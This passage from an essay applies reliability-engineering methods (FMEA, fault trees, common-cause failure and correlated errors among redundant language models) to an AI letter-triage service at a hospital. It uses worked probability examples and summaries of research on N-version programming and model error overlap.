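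A model's failure rate can depend on which provider a customer uses to reach it. In its worst hour, Anthropic's routing bug affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests overall. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent for customers who used the same model through Amazon's cloud service, and stayed below 0.0004 per cent for those using Google's. A hospital that had tested the model through one provider would have learned little about how it behaved through another that month.

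### One failure at a time

Critics of FMEA mainly object that it considers failures one at a time, while serious accidents usually require several. Anthropic's cases support this. The compiler bug caused harm only after engineers removed the workaround, and the instruction to write less reduced code quality in combination with other prompt changes. An analyst who examined each change alone might have approved them all. Adding rows for combinations soon becomes unmanageable, since 20 failure modes make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

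Defenders reply that FMEA is meant only to find single failures that are enough to cause harm by themselves, so that designers can remove them or add a safeguard, and to supply the list of failures that a fault tree then combines. The number of causes behind a bad answer also matters less to a customer. The hospital would receive a wrong label that looks right whether one bug or three had degraded the labelling model, and its table already has a row for that failure.

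The reply is fair about the supplier's internal faults, but it does not justify the 7 in that row. The rating reflects a guess that the checking model will catch some of the wrong labels and miss many. The accuracy of that guess depends on how often the two models are wrong about the same letter, which an analyst cannot learn by studying the labelling model alone.

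## Fault trees that contain an AI component

A fault tree works backwards from a single unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it, whereas FMEA considers failures one at a time. Engineers developed the method in the early 1960s, and US aviation and nuclear power regulators now require it, as Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note in *PFL* (2023).

NASA was slow to adopt fault tree analysis. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that an early calculation for the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back. The result discouraged NASA from such calculations, and it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

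### Building the tree

The unwanted event at the top of the tree is called the top event. For the referral service, it is "an urgent letter is booked as routine". The wording has to be precise, because the tree includes only what contributes to this event. Double bookings, for example, would need a separate tree.

The analyst writes the immediate causes of the top event beneath it and joins them with a gate. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at basic events, which don't need to be broken down further.

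If a letter sits unread in the referral service's manual queue for two days, the booking system puts the patient on the ordinary waiting list, so that no patient drops out altogether. The hospital's software also has a bug. It should send every letter with an unreadable reply to the manual queue, but for certain garbled replies it records "routine" and books the patient without running the checking model. The hospital has also changed a rule since the service began. An "urgent" label from the labelling model now stands, and the checking model reviews only letters labelled routine.

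The tree looks like this, with an invented probability for each basic event, per urgent letter:

- **An urgent letter is booked as routine** (OR)
  - A wrong label gets through (AND)
    - The labelling model misses the letter: 0.02
    - Nobody corrects the label (OR)
      - The checking model misses it too: 0.10
      - The clerk errs: 0.05
  - An outage delays the letter (AND)
    - The service is down: 0.005
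    - Staff do not work through the manual queue in time: 0.10
  - The software records an unreadable reply as routine: 0.001

### From combinations to a probability

A cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if no smaller set within it is enough. If both models miss the letter and the clerk would also have erred, those three events form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the two models' misses alone are enough.

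Let M stand for the labelling model's miss, C for the checking model's miss, K for the clerk's error, D for the service being down, Q for the neglected queue and U for the unreadable reply. The tree is then a formula:

T = (M and (C or K)) or (D and Q) or U

Multiplying out the brackets gives the minimal cut sets.

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability per urgent letter |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling model misses, checking model misses | 0.02 × 0.10 | 0.0020 |
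| Labelling model misses, clerk errs | 0.02 × 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| Service down, manual queue not worked in time | 0.005 × 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| Unreadable reply recorded as routine | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| Total | | 0.0045 |

In general terms, the calculation is:

P(cut set) = the product of the probabilities of its basic events

P(top event) ≈ the sum of P(cut set) over all minimal cut sets

The product is correct only if the basic events are independent. The sum is the rare-event approximation, which is slightly too high because it counts a letter twice if two cut sets occur together. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider it accurate when the basic events have probabilities below about 0.1. An exact calculation for this tree gives 0.0044, so the approximation introduces almost no error.

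At 50 urgent letters a day, 0.0045 means one wrong booking every four to five days, or about 82 a year.

The same arithmetic shows why the hospital changed its rule. Under the old rule, the checking model also reviewed letters that the labelling model had correctly labelled urgent. If it wrongly flagged one in ten of those labels as errors, and the clerk wrongly accepted one in 20 of those flags, this path would add 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. That is more than the rest of the tree combined, and would mean a wrong booking about every two days. The new rule removes this path, but gives early appointments to some patients who could have waited.

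An analyst could easily overlook that path, because it begins with the labelling model being right. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that starts from a model of how a system normally behaves, adds faults from a library, and works out which minimal combinations of faults lead to the top event. The program would find the path as long as somebody had listed "disputes a correct label" among the checking model's faults.

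### The model's share of the risk

Importance measures rank the basic events. The Fussell-Vesely importance of an event is the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing it. The labelling model's misses appear in two cut sets, which together account for 0.003 of the top event's probability of 0.0045, or 67 per cent.

Other measures are based on how the top event's probability would change if a basic event were impossible or certain. Risk reduction worth is the fall if the basic event never happened. Risk achievement worth is the rise if it were sure to happen, and Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend it for deciding which events need contingency plans. Birnbaum's measure is the sum of the two, so it doesn't depend on how likely the basic event is.

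| Basic event | Fussell-Vesely importance (per cent) | Probability of a wrong booking if the event is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling model misses the letter | 67 | 0.15 |
| Checking model misses it too | 44 | 0.02 |
| Clerk errs | 22 | 0.02 |
| Unreadable reply recorded as routine | 22 | 1 |
| Service down | 11 | 0.10 |
| Manual queue not worked in time | 11 | 0.009 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because most cut sets contain two events, and each event gets credit for the whole set.

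The labelling model's own misreadings account for 67 per cent of the risk. The other third comes from outages and garbled replies, which matter because the hospital relies on the model as a service. Even if the model never misread another letter, these would still cause a wrong booking about every 13 days.

Outages have a Fussell-Vesely importance of only 11 per cent, but on a day when the service is down, the probability of a wrong booking rises from 0.0044 to about 0.10, and the hospital can expect five wrong bookings. If the hospital has moved its letter-sorting staff to other work, and the remaining staff reach only 10 per cent of the queue in time, an outage day produces 45 wrong bookings. The average risk over the year nearly doubles, to 0.0085 per urgent letter, although neither the model nor the supplier has changed.

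If the supplier hosts both models, each of the four cut sets contains at least one event in its service: a misread letter, an outage or a garbled reply. The largest cut set contains only such events. If a different company hosted the checking model, every cut set would still include an event in the supplier's service, but no two-event cut set would lie entirely within one company's service.

The unreadable reply is a single point of failure because it is the only cut set with a single member. The tree might not show this if the analyst split the event into a garbled reply from the supplier and a bug in the hospital's software, because the cut set would then look as well protected as the others. But the bug is always there, so its probability is 1 and listing it as a separate event adds no protection. A programmer could fix the bug quickly, which would cut the total to 0.0035. To get the same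 benefit from a better model, the hospital would need to reduce the miss rate by a third.

### A subtree for each component

A large fault tree is hard to keep up to date because a change in one component may affect branches all over the tree. Component fault trees deal with this by giving each component its own small tree. Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck (2021) explain in *PANORover* how these trees fit together. The failures a component can pass on are its output failure modes, and those it can receive from its neighbours are its input failure modes. Gates and basic events inside the component's tree connect the two. The analyst then joins the trees in the same way as the real components are joined.

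The labelling model's output failure modes would be the four rows of the hospital's FMEA. If the hospital changed its model, it would replace the model's part of the fault tree and keep the parts for the clerk and the booking system.

Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, compared classic and component fault trees on two anonymised industrial systems. One system had two channels, each of which could steer the other's actuators if the other's control units failed. The engineers needed some time to be sure that their classic tree for this system was correct. The component tree confined nearly all the difficulty to the switch between the channels. It also helped teams question each other about specific failures, since a team that found it could be harmed by a wrong signal from a neighbouring component could ask that component's team what might cause one.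 Höfig and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove one modelling technique better than another, so their findings are best read as practitioners' experience.

They also warn that simply copying the subtree of a duplicated part can hide a cause that the two copies share, and that reusing a subtree in a new system without considering its new surroundings can be very risky. The classic tree they generated from the component version was logically identical to the hand-drawn one but hard to follow, which is a problem because certifying authorities still expect classic trees.

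That last warning matters most for AI. Another hospital could reuse the failure modes in the labelling model's subtree, since they would be the same there, but it would need to measure its own miss rate, because the rate was different on the second hospital's longer letters.

### Weaknesses that are not faults

The basic events in an ordinary component fault tree represent things that break. A learned component can do harm without breaking, because it is not good enough at its task. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a talk for the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), Zeller therefore adds a second kind of event, called a deficiency. A deficiency combines a weakness in the component, which Burton calls an insufficiency, with the condition that triggers it. The extended diagram is called a component fault and deficiency tree.

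Zeller tried the method on the PANORover, a self-driving toy vehicle. A person steers the rover by remote control, but it overrides the driver and slows down or brakes if it detects an obstacle. It combines readings from distance sensors with the output of a neural network that recognises objects in camera images. The analysis covered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. Zeller drew a tree for every component from the motors back to the sensors, and used the minimal cut sets to check whether each combination of failures and deficiencies had a safeguard.

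Putting faults and deficiencies into one tree is useful because they can combine. A dead distance sensor and a camera network that overlooks a dark object are each harmless alone, but dangerous together. The rover could still pass separate analyses of broken parts and weak algorithms.

The study contains no probabilities. Zeller lists the quantification of deficiencies as an open problem and suggests Bayesian networks as a possible solution. In a Bayesian network, each event has a probability for every combination of its causes, whereas an event in a fault tree has only a gate. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) also uses Bayesian networks. In a network for the referral service, "symptom mentioned late" could be an event that raises the miss rates of both models.

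Later work on a driverless regional train shows how hard it is to get the missing numbers. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) worked from a list of known weaknesses of AI and tried to show that each was under control in a system that detects obstacles on the track. They had methods for many of these weaknesses, including poor labels in the training data. But the project could not demonstrate that the system was reliable in unusual situations, or that the gap between synthetic and real training images did no harm. Unusual situations are the kind of triggering condition for which a deficiency tree needs a probability.

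### Putting a number on a learned component

Dong and colleagues did try to supply the number. Their main case is a simulated underwater vehicle that uses a neural network to recognise the pipelines and cables it inspects. They began with a HAZOP study and traced how misclassifying an object could affect the navigation software and bring the vehicle too close to the equipment. That chain of events became one branch of a fault tree.

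An analyst can use the tree to calculate the top event's probability from those of the basic events, or start with a tolerable risk for the top event and calculate how accurate the model must be. Suppose the referral hospital will accept one wrong booking a month, which is about 0.00067 per urgent letter. Outages and garbled replies alone contribute 0.0015, so even a perfect labelling model would not meet this target. Once the hospital has fixed the bug, the model can miss about one urgent letter in 900 and still meet it. By the rule of 3/n, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the model is within this limit would take about 2,700 urgent letters with no misses.

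To estimate the error rate, Dong and colleagues divide all possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i, they estimate how often the model is wrong there, λᵢ, and how likely an input in use is to fall there, Opᵢ. The overall probability of misclassifying the next input is the weighted sum:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

In a simple demonstration, each input is a point in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The model had an error rate of 0.0180 on its test data. Averaging over all cells equally gave 0.0030, and weighting the cells by how often inputs fall in them gave 0.0049. The weighted figure is higher than the plain average because the model makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also most common.

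An analyst who needs one probability for a basic event therefore has three candidates, and the largest is six times the smallest. The weighted figure is the right kind of quantity because it accounts for how people will use the system, but it may well be too low. Where a cell contains no data, Dong and colleagues take the model's own majority answer as correct. If the model is consistently wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts it as almost free of errors. The paper's upper confidence bound of 0.004899 is also doubtful, because the paper's own formula gives about 0.009 when applied to the variance printed next to it.

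Real images have too many possible values for this approach, so for the underwater vehicle Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers and sampled only some of the cells. They also tested a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Retraining its network to resist small changes in the image lowered the network's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such training can make a system less reliable overall. A retrained component needs a new number in the tree, even if the retraining was meant to make it safer.

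The top of the vehicle's fault tree also had a gap. Dong and colleagues wanted to require the vehicle to do at least as well as human divers and remote operators, but there were few records of their performance.

### Where the method breaks down

A fault tree gives each basic event one probability, but an AI component's probability of error depends on its inputs. At the second hospital, a miss rate of 10.5 per cent raises the risk of a wrong booking to about 0.017 per urgent letter, or nearly one a day. The risk also varies within the first hospital, where the model misses 1 per cent of urgent letters that mention the crucial symptom early and 20 per cent of those that mention it late. The risks of a wrong booking are then 0.003 and 0.0315, so a patient whose doctor puts the symptom at the end has about ten times the risk of other patients. The average of 0.0045 does not show this difference.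 The analyst can split the basic event by type of letter, but only for types that somebody has thought of.

A related problem is that failure rates can change gradually. For hardware, analysts usually calculate the probability of failure within a time t as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is a constant failure rate. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that a constant rate assumes parts do not wear out. A model does not wear out, but the letters it processes change. If its miss rate rose from 2 to 4 per cent over a year, the real risk would rise to 0.0075 while the hospital's documents still gave 0.0045. Dong and colleagues recommend continuing to estimate the key quantities once the system is in use.

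A fault tree cannot represent loops, because causes may only lead upwards. Suppose the supplier retrains the labelling model every month on the hospital's final labels. Each urgent letter booked as routine then becomes a training example that teaches the model to repeat the mistake, so the top event helps to cause one of its own basic events. The analyst has to cut the loop somewhere, for example by drawing a new tree for each month with an updated miss rate. Each month's tree may be accurate, but none of them shows that one month's errors help to cause the next month's.

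Every event in a fault tree either happens or does not, so a patient who waits two extra weeks counts the same as one who waits three extra months. A tree made up of failures also has no branch for an accident like the Mars Polar Lander's, in which every part met its requirements.

### A tree with uncertain numbers

Defenders of the method reply that a tree is useful even if its probabilities are poor. Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that a fault tree is a qualitative model, to which an analyst may add numbers. They report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20 per cent of the basic events accounted for more than 90 per cent of the risk. The events' importances often differed by factors of ten or more, so better data would hardly have changed their ranking.

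The referral tree is less clear-cut, because its importances range only from 11 to 67 per cent, but its ranking is fairly stable. The labelling model's misses remain the largest contributor as long as it misses more than about one urgent letter in 150. Doubling any one of the six probabilities raises the total to at most 0.0075. Doubling all six raises it to 0.016, which changes the rate from a wrong booking every four or five days to one nearly every day. That increase matters a great deal to patients, but it makes less difference to what the hospital should do next.

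One event is enough by itself to send an urgent patient to the ordinary waiting list, and every cut set involves the supplier. Both findings would hold even if all six probabilities were wrong. Such findings are a good answer to Khlaaf's objection that fault trees belong to hardware with measurable failure rates, at least for an analyst who wants to find weak points rather than prove that a risk is below some limit.

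The tree's structure can also be wrong. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that a tree covers only the faults that the analyst considered realistic. Before the hospital changed its rule, a tree without the path through a correct "urgent" label would have given less than half the true risk, however good its data. The analyst should therefore spend at least as much effort looking for missing branches as refining the probabilities. The first probability to check is the 0.002 for both models missing the same letter, because it is the largest of the four and comes from multiplying two error rates as if the errors were independent.

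## Redundant models and failures that occur together

In the referral tree, the probability that both models miss an urgent letter is the product of their miss rates, 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. For any two events, the correct rule is:

P(both miss) = P(labelling model misses) × P(checking model misses, given that the labelling model missed)

Multiplying the two overall miss rates gives the same answer only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one model does not change the probability of a miss by the other. The 0.10 is the checking model's miss rate over all urgent letters, but the rate that matters to patients is its miss rate on the letters the labelling model has already missed, which are likely to be the difficult ones.

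If the checking model misses half of those letters instead of a tenth, the probability of the largest cut set rises from 0.002 to 0.010, and the exact probability of a wrong booking rises from 0.0044 to 0.0120 per urgent letter. At 50 urgent letters a day, wrong bookings rise from about 0.22 to about 0.6 a day. Testing each model separately would not reveal this increase, because neither model's overall miss rate has changed.

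Testing both models on the same letters might show whether their errors are independent. Among the hospital's 400 old urgent letters, the labelling model would miss about eight. If the errors were independent, the checking model would probably miss one of the eight or none, and would miss four or more only about once in 200 such tests. Four misses would therefore be enough to reject the figure of 0.10, but not to replace it with a new estimate, because four out of eight is compatible with a true rate from 16 to 84 per cent. To estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points, the hospital would need nearly 100 letters that the labelling model had missed, and it receives only about one such letter a day.

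### Shared causes and the beta factor

In a common-cause failure, several parts fail from the same cause. For example, a flood may stop both of a plant's pumps, or a technician may have installed both incorrectly. Redundancy does not protect against such a cause, because the spare fails along with the part it should replace.

The simplest way to put this into a calculation is the beta-factor model. It assumes identical parts, each with a failure probability p, and attributes a fraction β of each part's failures to causes that disable all the parts at once. For two parts:

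P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each pump fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. With a β of 0.1, the probability that both fail is 0.00108, nearly eleven times as high. Almost all of it comes from the first term, which stays the same if the plant adds a third pump. For hardware, engineers commonly use a β between about 0.01 and 0.1.

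The same reasoning applies to the two referral models, although they are not identical. If the checking model misses half of the letters that the labelling model missed, shared causes account for about 45 per cent of the labelling model's misses, and coincidence explains the rest of the overlap. An analyst could add these causes to the fault tree as a new basic event directly under the top event, with a probability of 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009. This event would be a single point of failure, nine times as likely as the garbled reply, and would make up three quarters of the total risk.

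The value of β does not identify the cause, so the analyst looks for it by listing what the two parts have in common. The hospital's software sends both models the same text, so if it drops the second page of a scanned letter, neither model receives the symptom recorded on that page. Both models may follow the same written definition of "urgent". They may be versions of one underlying model, or have been trained on the same data. If one company hosts both, a single outage stops both.

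### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Parts can also fail together without a shared event such as a flood. David Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed this in 1985 with a model of programs that separate teams write to the same specification. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) explain the model's central idea, which is that the teams may make different mistakes but tend to find the same inputs hard.

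Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the failure rate of a typical version. Two teams that never communicate both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs, this gives:

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, so two versions fail together with probability greater than p², even if the teams worked in complete isolation.

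Suppose the hospital used two models like its labelling model, each missing 1 per cent of urgent letters with an early symptom and 20 per cent of those with a late one. One urgent letter in 20 has a late symptom, so each model's overall miss rate, p, is 0.0195. If the two models' misses were independent, the probability that both miss would be p², or 0.00038. The true probability is 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.20², or 0.0021, five and a half times as high. Nearly all the joint misses are letters with a late symptom.

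In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the result to versions that come from two different development processes, A and B:

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two processes are more likely to fail on the same inputs. It is negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly, and the pair then does better than independence would predict. Under this formula, the checking model could miss half of the letters that the labelling model misses but only 10 per cent of all letters, if it misses 92 per cent of letters with a late symptom and 5.7 per cent of the others.

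Shared training data can make the same cases hard for several models. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study models that learn from one dataset and a group of cases that may be missing from it. If the group makes up a share s of all cases, a sample of n cases contains none of them with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Suppose one urgent letter in 1,000 concerns a rare childhood illness. A training set of 1,000 urgent letters has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such letter, and a set of 3,000 still has a 5 per cent chance. If the set contains no such letter, training a second model on it would not help, because that model could not learn about the illness from it either. A second run can help with errors caused by randomness in training.

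### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, who did not communicate with each other, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random ones. The programs failed on the same cases significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later work by the same team traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of fault.

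In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which write and correct programs with little human help. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests and went on to the million random tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

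Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131.

Votes of three would have failed far less often if the programs had failed independently. A vote fails if at least two of its three members fail. At a failure rate of 387 in a million, the probability of this for independent programs is about 3 × 0.000387², or 0.00000045. That is 0.45 failures in a million tests, so the real votes failed about 290 times as often.

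The averages also hide how unevenly the failures were spread. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, while one failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Much of the gain from voting therefore came from outvoting one bad program.

Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 had no failures. Of these, 10,296 contained at least two flawless programs, so a faulty program could never win the vote. In the other 7,000 groups, at least two members had faults, and voting removed every failure in only 1,548. The remaining 5,452 groups failed about 416 times each on average, and none failed more than 419 times. Voting thus tended either to remove all the failures or to leave about as many as a typical faulty program had.

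The main reason was one geometry mistake. Two of the specification's 15 conditions require the smallest circle that contains three given points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake occurred in all three languages and in programs by several agents. Of the 210 pairs of faulty programs, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. The 11 programs by OpenAI's Codex that passed the screening had no failures, so any one of them alone would have done at least as well as any vote.

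### Mixing models, languages and people

Two studies from July 2026 examined which kinds of differences between programs make them less likely to fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. The programs that passed basic tests had, on average, a 0.88 probability of passing every test for their problem. Voting among three programs raised this to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91.

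Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting would have gained if the failures had been independent. Votes among three and five programs achieved 43 and 44 per cent of that gain. When all the programs came from one model, the figures fell to 27 and 24 per cent. Mixing languages helped a little, and varying the prompt made almost no difference.

They then read about 650 of the faulty programs and found what they call an "illusion of diversity". In one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. No combination of models did better than the best single model. The strongest pair reached 0.97, but one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone. The study left out the largest models, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

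Almeida and colleagues studied a more favourable arrangement, in which a pair fails only if both programs fail. The referral service is similar because a clerk reads any letter on which the two models disagree. The researchers used three old programming exercises to compare programs by 14 language models with thousands that people wrote before such models existed. They divided the average failure probability of a single program by that of a pair. This ratio is 1/p for independent programs that each fail with probability p.

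| Exercise | Failure probability of one program | Ratio if independent | Two by people | Two by models | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 |

Pairing a person's program with a model's usually worked best. On 3n+1, some of these mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, the case of negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had allowed for. People's programs and models' programs tended to fail on different inputs. On nearly three quarters of the 3n+1 tests, people's programs failed about 43 per cent of the time, while programs by commercial models failed about 2.5 per cent of the time.

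One pairing of people with weaker models reached a ratio of 2.9 million, but Almeida and colleagues attribute that pair's reliability almost entirely to the human program. On Factovisors, even the best pairing in the table achieved less than half a per cent of the ratio expected if failures were independent. All three exercises are small and old, and their solutions may have been in the models' training data.

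### Models that choose the same wrong answer

The referral models read letters rather than write programs, so studies of models' answers are closer to their work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In a second set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

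The 60 per cent is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Suppose two models each get 10 questions in 100 wrong. They might both be wrong on one question, as independence predicts, or on all ten, and the matching rate could be 60 per cent in either case. This rate is useful for votes, because wrong answers that differ cannot form a majority. It is no use to the hospital, because an urgent letter has only one possible wrong label, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

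Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate the two quantities. They multiply J, the probability that both models are wrong if at least one is, by E, the probability that their answers match if both are wrong. For the hospital, E is 1. J would be about 1.7 per cent if errors were independent, and about 9 per cent if the checking model missed half of the cases that the labelling model misses.

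Kim and colleagues found that two models' errors matched more often when the models came from the same company, and also when both models were more accurate, even if their makers and designs differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models. A customer who buys from two suppliers therefore cannot assume that the models are unrelated.

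It is unclear whether more accurate models still share more errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that on code, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Tieman and Markou studied 38 models, some as recent as GPT-5.6, but held accuracy constant to isolate other influences, so their main results do not answer the question. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) that forecast 568 events. This measure exaggerates what the models share because it subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast of an event, so two forecasters who always answered "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors.

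There is better evidence that newer models still fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 15 models in a group of leading systems were wrong on 16 of 480 questions from a mixed set and 6 of 200 from a harder one, about 3 per cent in each case. If 15 models were each independently wrong on 30 per cent of questions, they would all fail on about one question in 70 million. The observed rate was also far higher than predicted from the average correlation between pairs of models. Some of these questions may have had a wrong answer in the key, but on the others, no vote among the models could have produced the right answer.

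Choosing models for their differences reduces shared failures somewhat. Tieman and Markou collected models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better each pair's replies compressed together than separately. Replies that compress well together have a similar structure. Pairs with less similar replies tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, but the relationship was modest. Groups of five models chosen for their dissimilar replies gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for groups of equally accurate models. A hospital could use the method to shortlist models to use as checkers without any labelled letters, but it would still have to test them on letters that the labelling model had missed.

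### Guards and outside checkers

Many AI services include a guard model, which screens what the main model receives or produces and blocks anything it classifies as unsafe. Developers also use one model to grade another's work. Both depend on the second model detecting errors that the first missed.

Kim and colleagues had models grade other models, using each grader's own answers as the answer key. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This overrating was often larger for models from the grader's own company. Graders also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong.

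The hospital would have the same problem if it used the checking model to estimate how often the labelling model is wrong. If the checking model missed half of the letters that the labelling model missed, the hospital would record a miss rate of 1 per cent instead of 2. The supplier's test results would look better than they should, and the hospital's own monitoring would seem to confirm them.

Running the labelling model a second time with a different prompt would be the easiest check but probably the weakest, because changing the prompt made little difference in Nogueira and colleagues' results. A model from another company would probably share fewer errors with the labelling model. A check that works in a completely different way should share fewer still, which is one reason to consider the simple guards that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer.

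For example, a short program could search every letter labelled routine for phrases such as "unexplained weight loss" and send any match to the clerk. It would find the phrase wherever it appeared in the letter. If the program caught 60 per cent of the urgent letters that both models had missed, the number of missed urgent letters would fall from 0.6 to about 0.3 a day. If it also flagged a tenth of the routine letters, the clerk would have 95 more to read each day. The 60 per cent would have to be measured on letters that both models had missed, for the same reason that the checking model's 0.10 was misleading. If a doctor described the weight loss in unusual words, the program and both models might all miss the letter.

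### Splitting a safety requirement

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. A manufacturer may split a grade D requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to grade B, which requires less work. Each element must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. The manufacturer therefore has to look for causes that could disable both elements, and for ways the failure of one could cause the other to fail.

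This condition is sensible because the lower grade accepts a higher risk of faults in each element, on the assumption that the other will still work. If one fault can make both fail, the car has two weaker elements and no real backup. Two copies of the same software are the clearest example, since they share every design fault.

Two neural networks that learned from the same images are a less obvious example. Even if their code and structure differ completely, both may overlook a pedestrian in a kind of clothing that the images did not include. An engineer who wanted to split a requirement between them would need evidence about their joint failures on difficult inputs. Different suppliers or programming languages would not be enough, given how often the agents' programs failed on identical inputs. The case for splitting a requirement is stronger for Zeller's rover, because its distance sensors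 do not depend on recognising an object in an image. But the sensors and the image recognition share the software that combines their readings, and a fault there could defeat both.

### What a second model is worth

Critics can reasonably call redundancy illusory when its defenders calculate its benefit by multiplying failure rates. In the 2026 replication, that calculation was wrong by a factor of about 290, although the same votes cut the average number of failures by two thirds. The referral service shows how both can be true.

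| Arrangement | Missed urgent letters a day |
|---|---|
| Labelling model alone | 1.07 |
| With a checking model that misses half of the same letters | 0.60 |
| With a checking model whose errors are independent | 0.22 |
| A better labelling model, missing 1 per cent, alone | 0.57 |

With overlapping errors, the checking model achieves a little over half of the improvement expected if the errors were independent, somewhat more than the 43 or 44 per cent in the study by Nogueira and colleagues. The model still prevents late appointments for about 170 patients a year, so the hospital should not remove it merely because the original calculation was wrong. But the hospital should stop using the lower figure to decide how many staff it needs to read letters.

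The last row challenges the case for redundancy more seriously. A single model with half the miss rate does about as well as the two models together, and needs no clerk to settle disagreements. Nogueira and colleagues advise developers to test the strongest single model before they build a group. The better model would still benefit from a check, particularly by a model that tends to make mistakes on different letters.

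Using different models does not remove a cause of failure that lies in the instructions they share. Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared failures to a specification that was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. If the hospital's definition of "urgent" leaves out a warning sign, both models may label letters that mention it as routine, and a clerk who follows the same definition would agree.

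## System-theoretic analysis of accidents in which no part fails

If a service's models and clerk all follow an incomplete definition of "urgent", an analyst who looks for broken parts will find none. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built her account of accidents around cases like this. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method for finding them in advance.

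### Safety as a property of the whole

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, give a harmless example from the coast of Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move in exactly this way. Although the devices and the ferries all worked as intended, the rental cars disabled themselves and the ferries stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

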